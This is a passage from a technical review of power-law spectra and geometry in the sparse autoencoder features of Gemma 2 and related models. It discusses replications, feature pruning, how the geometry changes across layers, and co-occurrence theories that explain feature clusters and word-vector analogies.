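Only the first row repeats Li and colleagues' measurement. The other two describe how strongly and how often each feature fires, which can't be determined from the directions alone. Both quantities also fall much faster than a power law among the least-used features. The shallower slopes that Michaud and colleagues found for firing frequency in Gemma Scope happen to resemble the spectral slopes in the first row, but they describe a different quantity.

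The replication confirms that an uneven spectrum also appears with a different training method and in dictionaries of different sizes. Its slopes are surprising, however, because Li and colleagues found the steepest slope in the middle of the network and much shallower ones near both ends. By that pattern, a second-layer SAE should have a slope shallower than 0.47, but the replication's slopes are much steeper.

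The range of the fit could explain much of the discrepancy. Peter and Søgaard do not state how many eigenvalues they used. If they used all 2,304, their fits include the abrupt drop among the smallest eigenvalues, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out. That drop has a large effect on the slope even when the directions are random. A straight line fitted to the full Marchenko–Pastur spectrum has a slope of about −0.33 for 16,384 directions, −0.23 for 32,768 and −0.17 for 65,536. Its R² is about 0.75, even though the spectrum does not follow a power law.

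Peter and Søgaard also report that the decay is slightly less steep in larger dictionaries. This trend may come largely from sampling noise, because the decay for random directions also becomes less steep from the smallest dictionary to the largest, by about as much as the whole spread in Peter and Søgaard's exponents. However, slopes from different causes need not simply add up. The slopes they report are still far steeper than those for random directions, so the feature directions are uneven whether or not noise explains the trend. Fitting the first 100 eigenvalues of both sets of SAEs would show how much of the difference remains.

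The amount of training data could also matter, since Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, at most a tenth as many as the Gemma Scope SAEs. So could the use of TopK, which creates a different training incentive from a penalty on the number of active features. Neither study reports repeated training runs, which would show how much the slope varies between SAEs of the same design.

A stretched exponential with b = 0.4 would give an R² of 0.918, in the middle of the reported range, so the reported R² values do not establish the shape of the curve.

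They overstate the concentration of variance when they interpret the slopes as a hierarchy in which a small number of directions hold most of it. If the fitted lines described the whole spectrum, half of the variance would lie along roughly 270 to 540 of the 2,304 axes, compared with 800 or more for random directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which fits the same formula to activations in a model's feed-forward layers, classes even an exponent of about 0.8 as "spectral dilution", because so many axes share the variance.

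An axis is also different from a feature. In a dictionary of unit-length directions, every feature contributes equally to the total variance, however steep the spectrum. A small set of features therefore cannot account for most of it, though many features may have large components along the same few axes.

### Pruning the least important features

Peter and Søgaard studied these power laws because they wanted one large SAE that could also serve as several smaller ones. If a few features contribute most of the SAE's output, a user could rank the features by importance and keep only as many as needed. Reordering does not change an SAE's output, as long as the encoder and decoder use the same order.

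They tried two measures of a feature's importance, its average squared strength and its firing frequency. Ordering features by squared strength gave the lower reconstruction error at every size they tested. When they kept fewer features, they reduced the number active per token in the same proportion.

The alternative was a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of three nested dictionaries, which contain the first 16,384 features, the first 32,768, and all 65,536. The earlier features must therefore work without the later ones. Training all three sizes together takes little more computation than training the largest alone, because the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation, runs only once.

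The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better than the pruned SAE at every size. It also preserved more of Gemma's ability to predict text and kept the distances between activations closer to the originals. At full size, it performed about as well as an ordinary SAE, so the nesting reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

Pruning was still useful. The first 16,000 features of the pruned 65,000-feature SAE outperformed an ordinary 16,000-feature SAE that Peter and Søgaard trained from scratch. Pruning the 32,000-feature SAE to the same size worked even better than pruning the 65,000-feature one. They attribute this difference to feature splitting, because keeping only the strongest of the split features loses part of what the original feature covered.

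The pruned SAE was also more interpretable. Peter and Søgaard asked a language model to predict each feature's activity from a written explanation, and its predictions were more accurate for the ordinary SAE than for the Matryoshka SAE. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.74 for the innermost group of features and 0.57 for the outermost. The ordinary SAE's features also scored slightly higher when the language model judged whether highlighted words were the ones that activated a feature.

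None of this tests the claim about the spectrum, because the features are ordered by how strongly they fire, not by their direction. If the features were nearly perpendicular, deleting one would add roughly its average squared strength to the reconstruction error. If that squared strength fell as rank^−1.1, the top quarter of a 65,536-feature dictionary would hold about 93% of the total. Pruning would then work well even if the directions were random and their spectrum almost flat. Ordering by strength would achieve nothing if all the features were equally strong, even if the spectrum were very steep.

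A researcher could test the spectrum directly by projecting every decoder direction onto the first 100 or 1,000 principal axes, reconstructing the activations, and comparing the error with that from the same number of random axes. A steep spectrum would predict a clearly lower error for the principal axes only if the features along them also account for much of the activity, which would need to be checked separately.

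### From directions to activations

Li and colleagues report that the power law is much weaker in the model's activations than in the SAE's directions, and that the activations' eigenvalues decay more slowly. These are separate claims, because how fast a spectrum decays doesn't determine whether it follows a power law. Both are surprising, because the SAE learned its directions from the activations.

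The SAE's reconstruction, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, gives the relation between the two spectra. The constant b has no effect on the covariance, which is therefore

Cov(x̂) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) dᵢdⱼᵀ

If the strengths of different features are uncorrelated, only the terms with i = j remain:

Cov(x̂) = Σᵢ Var(fᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The corresponding matrix for the dictionary, ignoring its small average direction, is

C = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

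The activation covariance and the dictionary covariance are sums over the same feature directions, but the first weights each direction by the variance of its feature, while the second weights them all equally. A feature that fires strongly in every paragraph therefore counts as much in the dictionary's spectrum as one that fires once in a million tokens.

Unequal weights normally make a spectrum steeper. Suppose that 16,384 features have random directions and that their variances fall as rank^−1.1, in line with the slopes that Peter and Søgaard found for squared strength. The dictionary's first eigenvalue is then about 1.1 times the hundredth, as before. In the activations, each of the strongest features almost aligns with its own principal axis, and the first eigenvalue is roughly 100 times the hundredth. By this simple calculation, the activations should have a steeper spectrum than the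 dictionary, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues report.

Crowding weak features onto a few axes can reverse the prediction. In a plane, for example, 99 features could point along one axis, each with a variance of 1, while one feature with a variance of 99 points along the other. The dictionary would then have 99% of its variance on the first axis, even though the activations vary equally along both. If this happens in Gemma, the power law in the dictionary would mainly describe where the SAE puts its many rarely used features, rather than the shape of the space the model uses most.

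Correlations between features also change the result. Take two features with cosine s, equal variance v and a correlation of r between their strengths. The two eigenvalues of their joint covariance are

v(1 + s)(1 + r) and v(1 − s)(1 − r)

Many neighbouring features in the lobes have similar directions and tend to activate together, so their cosine similarity s and correlation r are both positive. This correlation makes the activation spectrum even steeper. With s = 0.62 and r = 0, the first eigenvalue is 4.3 times the second. The ratio rises to 7.9 when r = 0.3 and falls to 2.3 when r = −0.3.

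Negative correlations would therefore help explain slower decay in the activations' spectrum, but sparse features can hardly have strong negative correlations. Two features that each fire on 0.25% of tokens, always with the same strength and never together, have a correlation of only −0.0025. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) measures the variety of combinations of active features separately from the cosines between dictionary features. It notes that a dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input. Such features make the dictionary's spectrum steeper, but the correlation between them has no large effect.

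The real activation also includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which is missing from x̂. If this error spreads over many axes, it raises the small eigenvalues and slows the decay, but it should affect the largest eigenvalues only to a limited extent.

### Other measurements of activations

Another group's results make the claim about activations look less general. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) passed about 10,000 text sequences through each model they studied from two open families, OLMo and Pythia. They took the final layer's activation at the last token of each sequence, subtracted the average and computed the eigenvalues. They describe the spectrum as heavy-tailed and summarise it with a power law. The exponent rose and fell during training, so a model's design alone does not determine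 it.

This makes it unsafe to assume that a slow, weakly regular decay holds for language models in general, though it does not refute the measurement in Gemma, since the models, layers and choice of tokens all differ. Li, Agrawal and colleagues also found that large eigenvalues are a poor guide to importance. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of a set of science questions correctly. Its score was 84.9% with the ten highest-variance axes of its activations removed, but only 22.5% when those ten were all that was kept. The information it uses to answer must therefore lie mostly along axes with less variance.

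The way researchers prepare the activations can also change the spectrum. The definition in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) does not subtract the average activation. In a residual stream, this average can be large, and leaving it in adds one very large eigenvalue. If this makes the first eigenvalue 1,000 times larger and leaves the next 99 unchanged, the fitted slope over the first 100 becomes steeper by about 0.29. The points also fit a straight line less well, so the spectrum looks less like a power law.

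Activations can be scaled in several ways, each with a different effect on the spectrum. Multiplying all activations by one number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Dividing each activation by its own length reduces the influence of a few tokens with unusually large activations, which could otherwise dominate the first axes. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives every coordinate the same variance, which tends to flatten the spectrum. The eigenvalues could then decay slowly even if they would decay quickly without this step.

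Li and colleagues call their matrix a covariance matrix, which normally implies subtracting the average. In describing the comparison, however, they do not say whether they did this, whether they applied any scaling, or how many tokens they used and which ones. They have published their code, so others can check these steps and rerun the comparison with different choices.

A more informative calculation would connect the two spectra directly. A researcher could measure the variance of every feature and the correlations between features in one pass over a large body of text. They could then compute the spectrum of Σ Var(fᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ, add the correlations, and finally add the reconstruction error to get the spectrum of the real activations. The step at which the decay slows would show whether the variances, the correlations or the reconstruction error cause it.

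Li and colleagues have already computed part of what this requires. For each feature j of one layer 12 SAE, they calculated a score from the principal axes v₁, v₂, … of the activations:

score(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ i · (vᵢ · dⱼ)²

where n is the number of axes. A feature that points along the strongest axis scores close to 0, one along the weakest scores 1, and a random direction scores about 0.5. Averaging (vᵢ · dⱼ)² over all features, instead of summing over axes, gives the dictionary's variance along activation axis i. A plot of this quantity against i would show whether the dictionary's long axes are also the ones along which the model's activations vary most, or whether rarely used features crowd into directions where the activations vary little.

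## How the geometry changes from layer to layer

The slope of −0.47 comes from layer 12, near the middle of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Li and colleagues fitted the same kind of line at other layers and found much shallower slopes near both ends of the network. Several of their other measurements also differ between the middle and the ends.

### Slope and volume

| Layer | Slope | First eigenvalue ÷ hundredth | Variance along the first 100 axes |
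|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 18% |
| 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 9% |

Li and colleagues give the slopes, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column assumes that each slope continues through all 2,304 axes. Random directions would have a slope of about −0.03 and 8% of their variance along the first 100 axes. The clouds at layers 0 and 24 are much rounder than the one at layer 12, but chance cannot explain their slopes either.

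Li and colleagues also computed the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues, and treated it as the effective volume of the cloud. Its logarithm, Σ log λᵢ, peaks in the intermediate layers, as does the steepness of the slope.

The cloud can be both more elongated and larger in volume in the middle layers because Li and colleagues kept only the first 100 axes for this analysis. A steeper spectrum moves variance onto those axes from the other 2,204, which can increase the product of their eigenvalues. Across all the axes, stretching a cloud with a fixed total variance makes the product smaller. For example, two axes with variances of 0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while variances of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09.

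If each slope continued through the whole spectrum, the log-determinant over the first 100 axes would rise from about −703 at layer 0 to −644 at layer 12, but over all 2,304 axes it would fall from about −17,900 to −18,200. The steeper slope thus predicts the peak in volume, so the peak adds little independent evidence.

### Relations and shared activity

A third measurement is the silhouette score of the relations between word pairs in the model's activations, after linear discriminant analysis. For each difference between two paired words, the score compares the average distance a to others of the same relation with the average distance b to those of the nearest other relation:

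s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Li and colleagues found the relations easier to separate at layer 12, where, they suggest, the model starts to process its input at the level of concepts.

The separation that the projection can create by chance depends mainly on the number of word pairs and dimensions. These should be the same at every layer, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference between layers. The result is reasonable evidence that the middle layers represent these relations more clearly, but it doesn't show that the feature directions form better parallelograms there.

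The link between cosine similarity and phi is also stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0. Features for single words could explain the weaker link at layer 0. The directions for "park" and "parks" may be close because the words are similar, even though a passage that contains one need not contain the other.

### Clustering entropy

A cloud can have the same covariance as a smooth Gaussian cloud and still contain dense clumps. To measure this, Li and colleagues estimated the entropy of the distribution behind the feature directions. Entropy is high when points spread over a large region and low when they crowd into small ones. Their estimate uses the distance rᵢ from each feature to its k-th nearest neighbour:

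H = (d/n) Σ log(rᵢ + θ) + log(n − 1) − Ψ

Here n is the number of features and d is the number of dimensions, 100 after the reduction. Ψ is a constant from the estimation method. Li and colleagues do not explain θ, which is probably a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero when two features coincide. The standard formula also includes the logarithm of the volume of a unit ball, about −91 in 100 dimensions. Leaving it out would shift the result by the same amount at every layer.

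A Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. Its entropy is

H(Gaussian) = (d/2)(1 + log 2π) + ½ Σ log λᵢ

Li and colleagues define the clustering entropy as H(Gaussian) − H. It should be zero for a Gaussian cloud and grow as the points form clumps.

Both versions of the paper print the Gaussian formula without the ½ before the sum. The factor matters because clustering should not depend on the units of measurement. Doubling every coordinate raises both H and the correct Gaussian entropy by 100 × ln 2, or about 69, so their difference stays the same. The value from the printed formula rises by about 139, which makes the same cloud look more clustered just because it is larger.

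The printed formula therefore adds half the log-determinant to the comparison between layers. With the values above, this term would be about 30 higher at layer 12 than at layer 0, even if the two clouds were equally clumpy. The missing factor may only be a misprint. Li and colleagues' published code should show which formula they used for their plot.

The description of the result is also inconsistent. The text calls the cloud "strongly clustered" in the middle layers, which should mean high clustering entropy under the definition, but the plot's caption reports "reduced clustering entropy" there and higher values in early and late layers. The journal version adds a sentence that treats the two statements as agreeing. They would agree if the plot showed H itself, because crowded points lower H. But H also depends on the cloud's width along each axis, so it doesn't isolate clustering.

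The estimator is also unreliable in so many dimensions. It assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the k-th neighbour, but for 16,384 points from a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is typically about three-quarters as far away as an average point. The resulting error depends on the shape of the spectrum, which differs between layers. Researchers could correct for it by drawing the same number of Gaussian points with each layer's covariance and applying the same estimator to them. Without that correction, the clustering entropy is weak evidence for any trend with depth.

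### A bottleneck in the middle

Li and colleagues write that the steeper slope "may hint" at a bottleneck, in which the middle layers compress information into fewer principal components, perhaps to represent abstract ideas more efficiently. On this view, early layers would deal with individual words, middle layers with a smaller set of general concepts, and late layers with the next token.

Any such compression is mild. One way to count a cloud's effective dimensions is

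(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

which equals k if k axes share the variance equally and the others have none. Random directions in the same space have about 2,000 effective dimensions. If the slope of −0.47 held across the whole spectrum, the cloud at layer 12 would still have about 1,200.

A bottleneck in the middle layers would have to pack the same information into fewer directions, and later layers would have to unpack it. The late layers cannot recover information that the middle layers discard, because each layer of a transformer computes its output from the activations of the layer before. Anything missing from every position at layer 12 is also missing at layer 24.

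The spectrum of the dictionary is poor evidence for a bottleneck in the middle layers, because it weights rare and common features equally. The next layer receives the activations, and Li and colleagues do not report that the spectrum of the activations is steepest in the middle layers. A test of the bottleneck should therefore start with the activations at each layer and measure how many axes the model needs to preserve its predictions.

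### Features tied to single tokens

A simpler explanation is that features near the ends of the network represent different things from those in the middle. Many features in the earliest layers represent single tokens. Distinguishing thousands of tokens could favour directions that spread widely, whereas features for code or scientific prose could share a few broad axes. Near the output, the model must again distinguish between tokens to predict the next one.

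*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. It compares feature directions with the model's vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share of features with a clear link to tokens is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. This U shape resembles the pattern of the slopes. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the study could separate the two roles, early features specialise in recognising input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

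Two curves with the same shape do not establish a cause, but a researcher could test for one by removing the features linked to tokens at every layer and fitting the slopes again. If the slopes at layers 0 and 24 then moved close to the slope at layer 12, token features would probably explain the difference. The test would need a control that removes the same number of other features, because the number of features also affects the spectrum.

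Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They looked for features that fire mainly on one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". For GPT-2 small, at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activate a feature most had to be one word, and the strongest activation had to exceed the second by at least 30% of its own value. They found 364 such features, 331 of them in layer 0.

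The decoder directions of single-token features in that layer had an average cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 for the other features. They share a common direction rather than spreading out, which should make the spectrum slightly steeper. But the 331 single-token features make up only 1.3% of the layer's dictionary, too few to shape its spectrum. Cho and colleagues also found that these features almost never fire together, even though their directions are close. We would expect this if single-token features weaken the link between cosine and phi at layer 0.

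For Gemma, Cho and colleagues counted single-token features by comparing each decoder direction with the token embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the model. A feature qualified if its best match had a cosine above 0.2 and stood out more than the best matches of 99% of the features at that layer. This rule limits single-token features to 1% of each layer. In Gemma 2 2B the limit is 164 features, and the method found 82 at layer 0, 157 at layer 2 and 110 at layer 11. Because of the limit, these counts cannot show whether most early features stand for single tokens.

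A trend with depth can depend on the SAE. At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.95% of the Gemma Scope features qualified, close to the highest share among the first 12 layers. In another set of SAEs for the same model, with about 33,000 features and a different training method, the share at layer 1 was 0.20%, the lowest in that range. By layer 9, the Gemma Scope share had fallen to 0.60% and the share in the other set had risen to 0.97%.

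### Intrinsic dimension

Cho and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions a set of points occupies locally, even if the set is curved. They estimated it from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours in a plane and eight times as many in three-dimensional space.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Single-token features | Other features |
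|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106.5 | 180.4 |
| Middle | 35.8 | 498.7 |
| Final | 42.1 | 512.3 |

The estimate for single-token features is lowest in the middle layers, but these features are a tiny part of the dictionary. For the remaining features, the estimate nearly triples between layer 0 and the middle layers and then stays high. A bottleneck that squeezed most features into fewer dimensions would more likely produce a dip.

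The two results can both be true, because intrinsic dimension depends on close neighbours, while the spectrum describes the spread of the whole cloud. A cloud could be long and thin overall even if every point in it has close neighbours in many directions.

This estimator would give an intrinsic dimension of only about 340 for 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and about 200 for 120 of them, so sample size alone could produce part of the gap between the columns. The middle-layer value of 498.7 is higher than the estimates for random directions, which is surprising because real features have unusually close neighbours. For GPT-2, Cho and colleagues report an intrinsic dimension of 31.4 for single-token features in the final layer, but they counted no such features there, and the estimator needs at least 11.

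### Axes that turn between layers

A steeper spectrum at layer 12 could mean that the axes of the early layers have become longer, or that new ones have replaced them. To compare neighbouring layers, Cho and colleagues took the 50 main axes of each layer's decoder directions and measured how closely the two 50-dimensional subspaces align:

alignment = (1/50) Σ cos θᵢ

The θᵢ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. The alignment is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

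| Layers compared | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Average of later pairs | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Two random subspaces | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Cho and colleagues do not give the values in the last row, which follow from the number of dimensions. Compared with those values, the axes of GPT-2's first two layers are hardly more alike than random ones. After that, GPT-2 keeps nearly the same main axes from each layer to the next. In Gemma, the main axes change substantially throughout, so the long axes at layer 12 are probably not the ones that were longest at layer 0.

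Individual features change less than the main axes of the cloud. In Gemma, 82.8% of layer 0 features have no match at layer 1 with a cosine above 0.3, and 51.9% of layer 1 features have none at layer 2. For later pairs of layers, the share is below 5%, so most features have a recognisable successor even though the main axes keep turning. The axes can turn this way because each reflects small shared tendencies among thousands of directions. A feature can also turn by more than 70 degrees and still count as matched under the 0.3 threshold.

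The effect of single-token features also changes with depth. Cho and colleagues subtracted one feature at a time from Gemma's activations and measured the drop in the logit of its token, using random features of similar strength as the control. With the Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Early deletions caused about seven times as much disruption in the layers that followed. Early features therefore seem to affect the output mostly through later computation, while late ones act on it directly. This trend runs broadly in one direction through the network, unlike the slopes, which reverse.

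### Differences between the autoencoders

Each layer has its own SAE, and some may be better than others. *Feature Geometry*, an online study of the cosines between decoder directions at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, assumes that the SAEs are equally good, because Google trained them in similar ways. If that were true, differences between the clouds would reflect differences between the model's layers.

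Later measurements cast doubt on this assumption. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports the reconstruction error of Gemma Scope SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the error peaks in the middle of the network on two collections of text. *SAEBench* (2025), which scores SAEs on several practical tasks, also finds substantial differences between layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model, though the pattern depends on the task. For example, SAEs from later layers are better at detecting a concept from a few features, while those from earlier layers work best for removing knowledge from the model.

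The SAEs also differ in sparsity. Gemma Scope offers several for each layer, with different average numbers of active features. Li and colleagues used SAEs averaging 41 and 176 active features for different analyses of layer 12, and they do not list the average for each layer in the slope comparison. If an SAE is so sparse that it mixes correlated features, the mixing would also steepen the spectrum.

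In *The Geometric Wall*, SAEs with more active features had lower errors, but the error still rose and fell with depth at every level of sparsity, so sparsity alone is unlikely to explain the error. Researchers could test whether the same holds for the slope by fitting it for every Gemma Scope SAE at a given layer.

If the slope and the error do peak together, the cause may be the shape of the activations rather than a poor SAE. The activations in the middle layers may have a more complicated shape, which could both make them harder to reconstruct and change how the SAE arranges its directions. *The Geometric Wall* finds that measures of the activations' geometry predict the error at held-out layers better than depth alone does.

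### Other networks

Spectra often change with depth, even in networks that don't process language. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measures the activations that a set of small images produces in three types of network, including some with random, untrained weights. The spectrum at every layer is close to a power law, with an R² of at least 0.97 over ranks 11 to 200, but the exponent changes from layer to layer in ways that depend on the network's design and training. In a separate test on artificial data, one random layer made the slope shallower by up to 0.26. The slopes at layers 0 and 12 of Gemma differ by 0.23, so a change of that size need not involve abstract concepts. The comparison is loose because the artificial data started with a much steeper slope and the paper's spectra describe activations rather than sparse autoencoder features.

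*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) also gives little support to the idea that a cleaner or steeper power law marks the most useful layers. It tested which layers of 25 language models gave the best results on 13 datasets. The best layer depended on the task and on how the researchers turned each text into a single vector. It was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs that averaged the vectors of all tokens, and in the last third in 66.8% of runs that used the vector of a special summary token.

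Batra and colleagues then built a score for choosing a layer without labels. The score is higher for layers with a broad spectrum, a poor fit to a power law and stable axes, and slightly higher for late-middle layers. In models that read text in both directions, the chosen layer beat the final layer by an average of 1.20 percentage points, out of a possible 3.00. Removing the term for breadth eliminated the gain, and removing the term for poor fit reduced it to 0.72. The quality of the power-law fit was more informative than the exponent.

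Breadth helped and a good power law did not, which is the opposite of what a simple bottleneck account suggests. But the gain was only 0.11 points for models that, like Gemma, predict the next token from left to right. The score also describes activations, so we can't use it to determine why the SAE's directions are most uneven at layer 12.

No one appears to have published a repetition of the layer-by-layer slope measurements outside Gemma 2. Peter and Søgaard found steep slopes in their own SAEs, but those SAEs all came from the second layer. Cho and colleagues cover more models but don't report slopes. Llama Scope has suitable SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope 2 has them for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 family. A repetition would need only the decoder matrices. It should fit the slopes over the same 100 ranks at every layer, compare SAEs with similar sparsity, and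 report their reconstruction errors beside the slopes.

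## Explanations from the statistics of text and from learning

Li and colleagues describe the geometry of SAE features but don't explain why it forms. Later theories trace parts of it to the training text, mainly to which words appear together. The most direct theory uses correlated features in the toy model of superposition, where independent features spread apart.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with n features in m dimensions. They write its output for feature i as

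x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If features are sparse and independent, the interference has nothing to do with xᵢ and acts as noise. The network then needs ‖Wᵢ‖² close to 1 to pass on the signal at full strength, small dot products to limit the noise, and a negative offset bᵢ so that the ReLU removes the rest.

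Suppose that two features always have the same value x. The network can give both the same direction, with a squared length of ½. The output for each is then ½x + ½x = x, which is correct. Half of this comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other feature. Two perpendicular directions of length one would also work, but they take up two dimensions and have twice the total squared length. Sharing a direction causes errors when one feature occurs without the other, because both outputs are then ½x. A negative offset reduces the false output, but it also weakens the true one.

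Prieto and colleagues use principal component analysis to extend this to many features. If all the variation in the features fits into m principal components, WᵀW can be the projection onto those components. Reconstruction is then perfect, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, exactly the part of xᵢ missing from the signal. In real text, the variation fits into a few components only approximately, but closely enough for much of the interference to help. The ReLU can suppress much of the interference that doesn't.

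Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises the sum of squared weights, favours the projection because its sum is smaller. Filtering out interference takes a squared length of about 1 for every feature represented, so the total is close to n, the number of features. The total for the projection is m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 200. An average feature in the projection therefore has a squared length of 0.02, which means that 2% of its output comes from the feature itself and 98% comes from other features.

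The argument explains which way a network is pushed, but not the point at which it switches from one arrangement to the other. A projection loses all variation outside its m components, while a network that filters can keep its weights smaller by ignoring rare features. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a circle, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12 it made all their directions perpendicular.

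### Bags of words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on real correlations in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each sample is a bag of words, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the network on about 1.6 million samples and held out another 180,000 for validation. Every feature is a known word, so they didn't need an SAE to find the directions.

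With 200 dimensions, a UMAP map of the word directions showed clear clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly landed among related words. A feature's position can therefore be meaningful even when the network lacks the capacity to represent the feature accurately.

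The evidence for clusters comes from maps and shares their weaknesses. But every run used the same words and text, so only the number of dimensions or the weight decay can explain why clusters appeared in some runs and not in others. The network has 50 words per dimension at the smaller size and 12.5 at the larger. Nobody knows how many features a language model like Gemma stores per dimension, so it is harder to place one on this scale.

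Individual words illustrate the mechanism. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network outputs only about 0.2 for it, although the correct value is 1. Words such as "December" raise the output, and in 81% of validation samples containing "Christmas", the other words bring it closer to 1. The network can barely recover "Beatles" from that word alone, but in real text its output explains more than half of the word's variance.

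In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months form a circle because the correlations between the months are circular. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the raw month data already produces a circle.

Different groups of words lose this order at different numbers of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals still lay in order. At 800 dimensions, a purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. A single network can contain both the even spacing of the original toy model and clusters, which that model doesn't predict.

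The researchers also found clusters and a circle of weekdays using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A two-layer transformer produced clusters and a circle of months, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared in a passage. That task is much closer to the bag of words than next-token prediction is.

### Features that carry a value

Some circles form without any correlations. Networks that learn addition on a clock face, for example, arrange the numbers in a circle even if every pair of numbers appears equally often. To explain such circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as latitude.

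Features that encode whether something is present need no particular arrangement of directions, unless the features are correlated and the network has too few dimensions to give each its own. Features that encode a value produce order automatically. For example, if a network stores the latitude and longitude of every city, plotting the cities by those two values gives a map.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. The training data covered 1,000 cities and no pair appeared more than once, so it contained no useful correlations between cities. Even so, a linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network answered 97.9% of test questions correctly, 93.2% when the researchers kept only the part of each city's vector that encodes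 its coordinates, and 22.4% when they removed that part.

A circle of weekdays in a language model could arise from value coding, from correlations in text, or from both. Mistral uses its circle to calculate with days, which suggests value coding, but weekdays are also correlated in text. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the geometry follows the correlations between features. For SAE features, the result of that check may depend on whether researchers count co-occurrences by token or by passage.

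### Why word vectors form parallelograms

Co-occurrence also explains the analogies in word embeddings. In the model proposed by *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, every word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or royal. Each attribute changes the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. Write

R(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

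for how often words i and j occur together, relative to chance. Suppose that R is multiplied by 1.5 if the two words have the same gender and by 0.5 if they don't, and by 1.8 if they match in royalty and by 0.2 if they don't. The table shows the results for the context word "princess", which is female and royal.

| Word | R with "princess" | Logarithm of R |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | −2.30 |
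| Woman | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | −1.20 |
| King | 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Queen | 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 | 0.99 |

The steps from man to woman and from king to queen both add 1.10 to the logarithm, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the royalty factor cancels in the subtraction. The two steps also add equal amounts for every other context word. If the dot product of any two word vectors equals the logarithm of R, then woman − man and queen − king have the same dot product with every word. They must therefore be the same vector, so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

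The parallelogram also largely survives random noise in the co-occurrence counts, and even the removal of all counts for pairs such as king and queen, because a word's vector depends on how often it co-occurs with thousands of other words.

Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than words, so they cannot reproduce the whole table of co-occurrences. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which part training keeps. They made four assumptions:

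- a polynomial replaces the Word2vec loss, which it matches closely for small vectors;
- weights on the word pairs make every pair count equally;
- training starts from very small random vectors;
- training proceeds in tiny steps on the exact statistics of the text.

They also gave each word one vector, where Word2vec uses two. Training then minimises ‖VVᵀ − M‖², where the rows of V are the word vectors and

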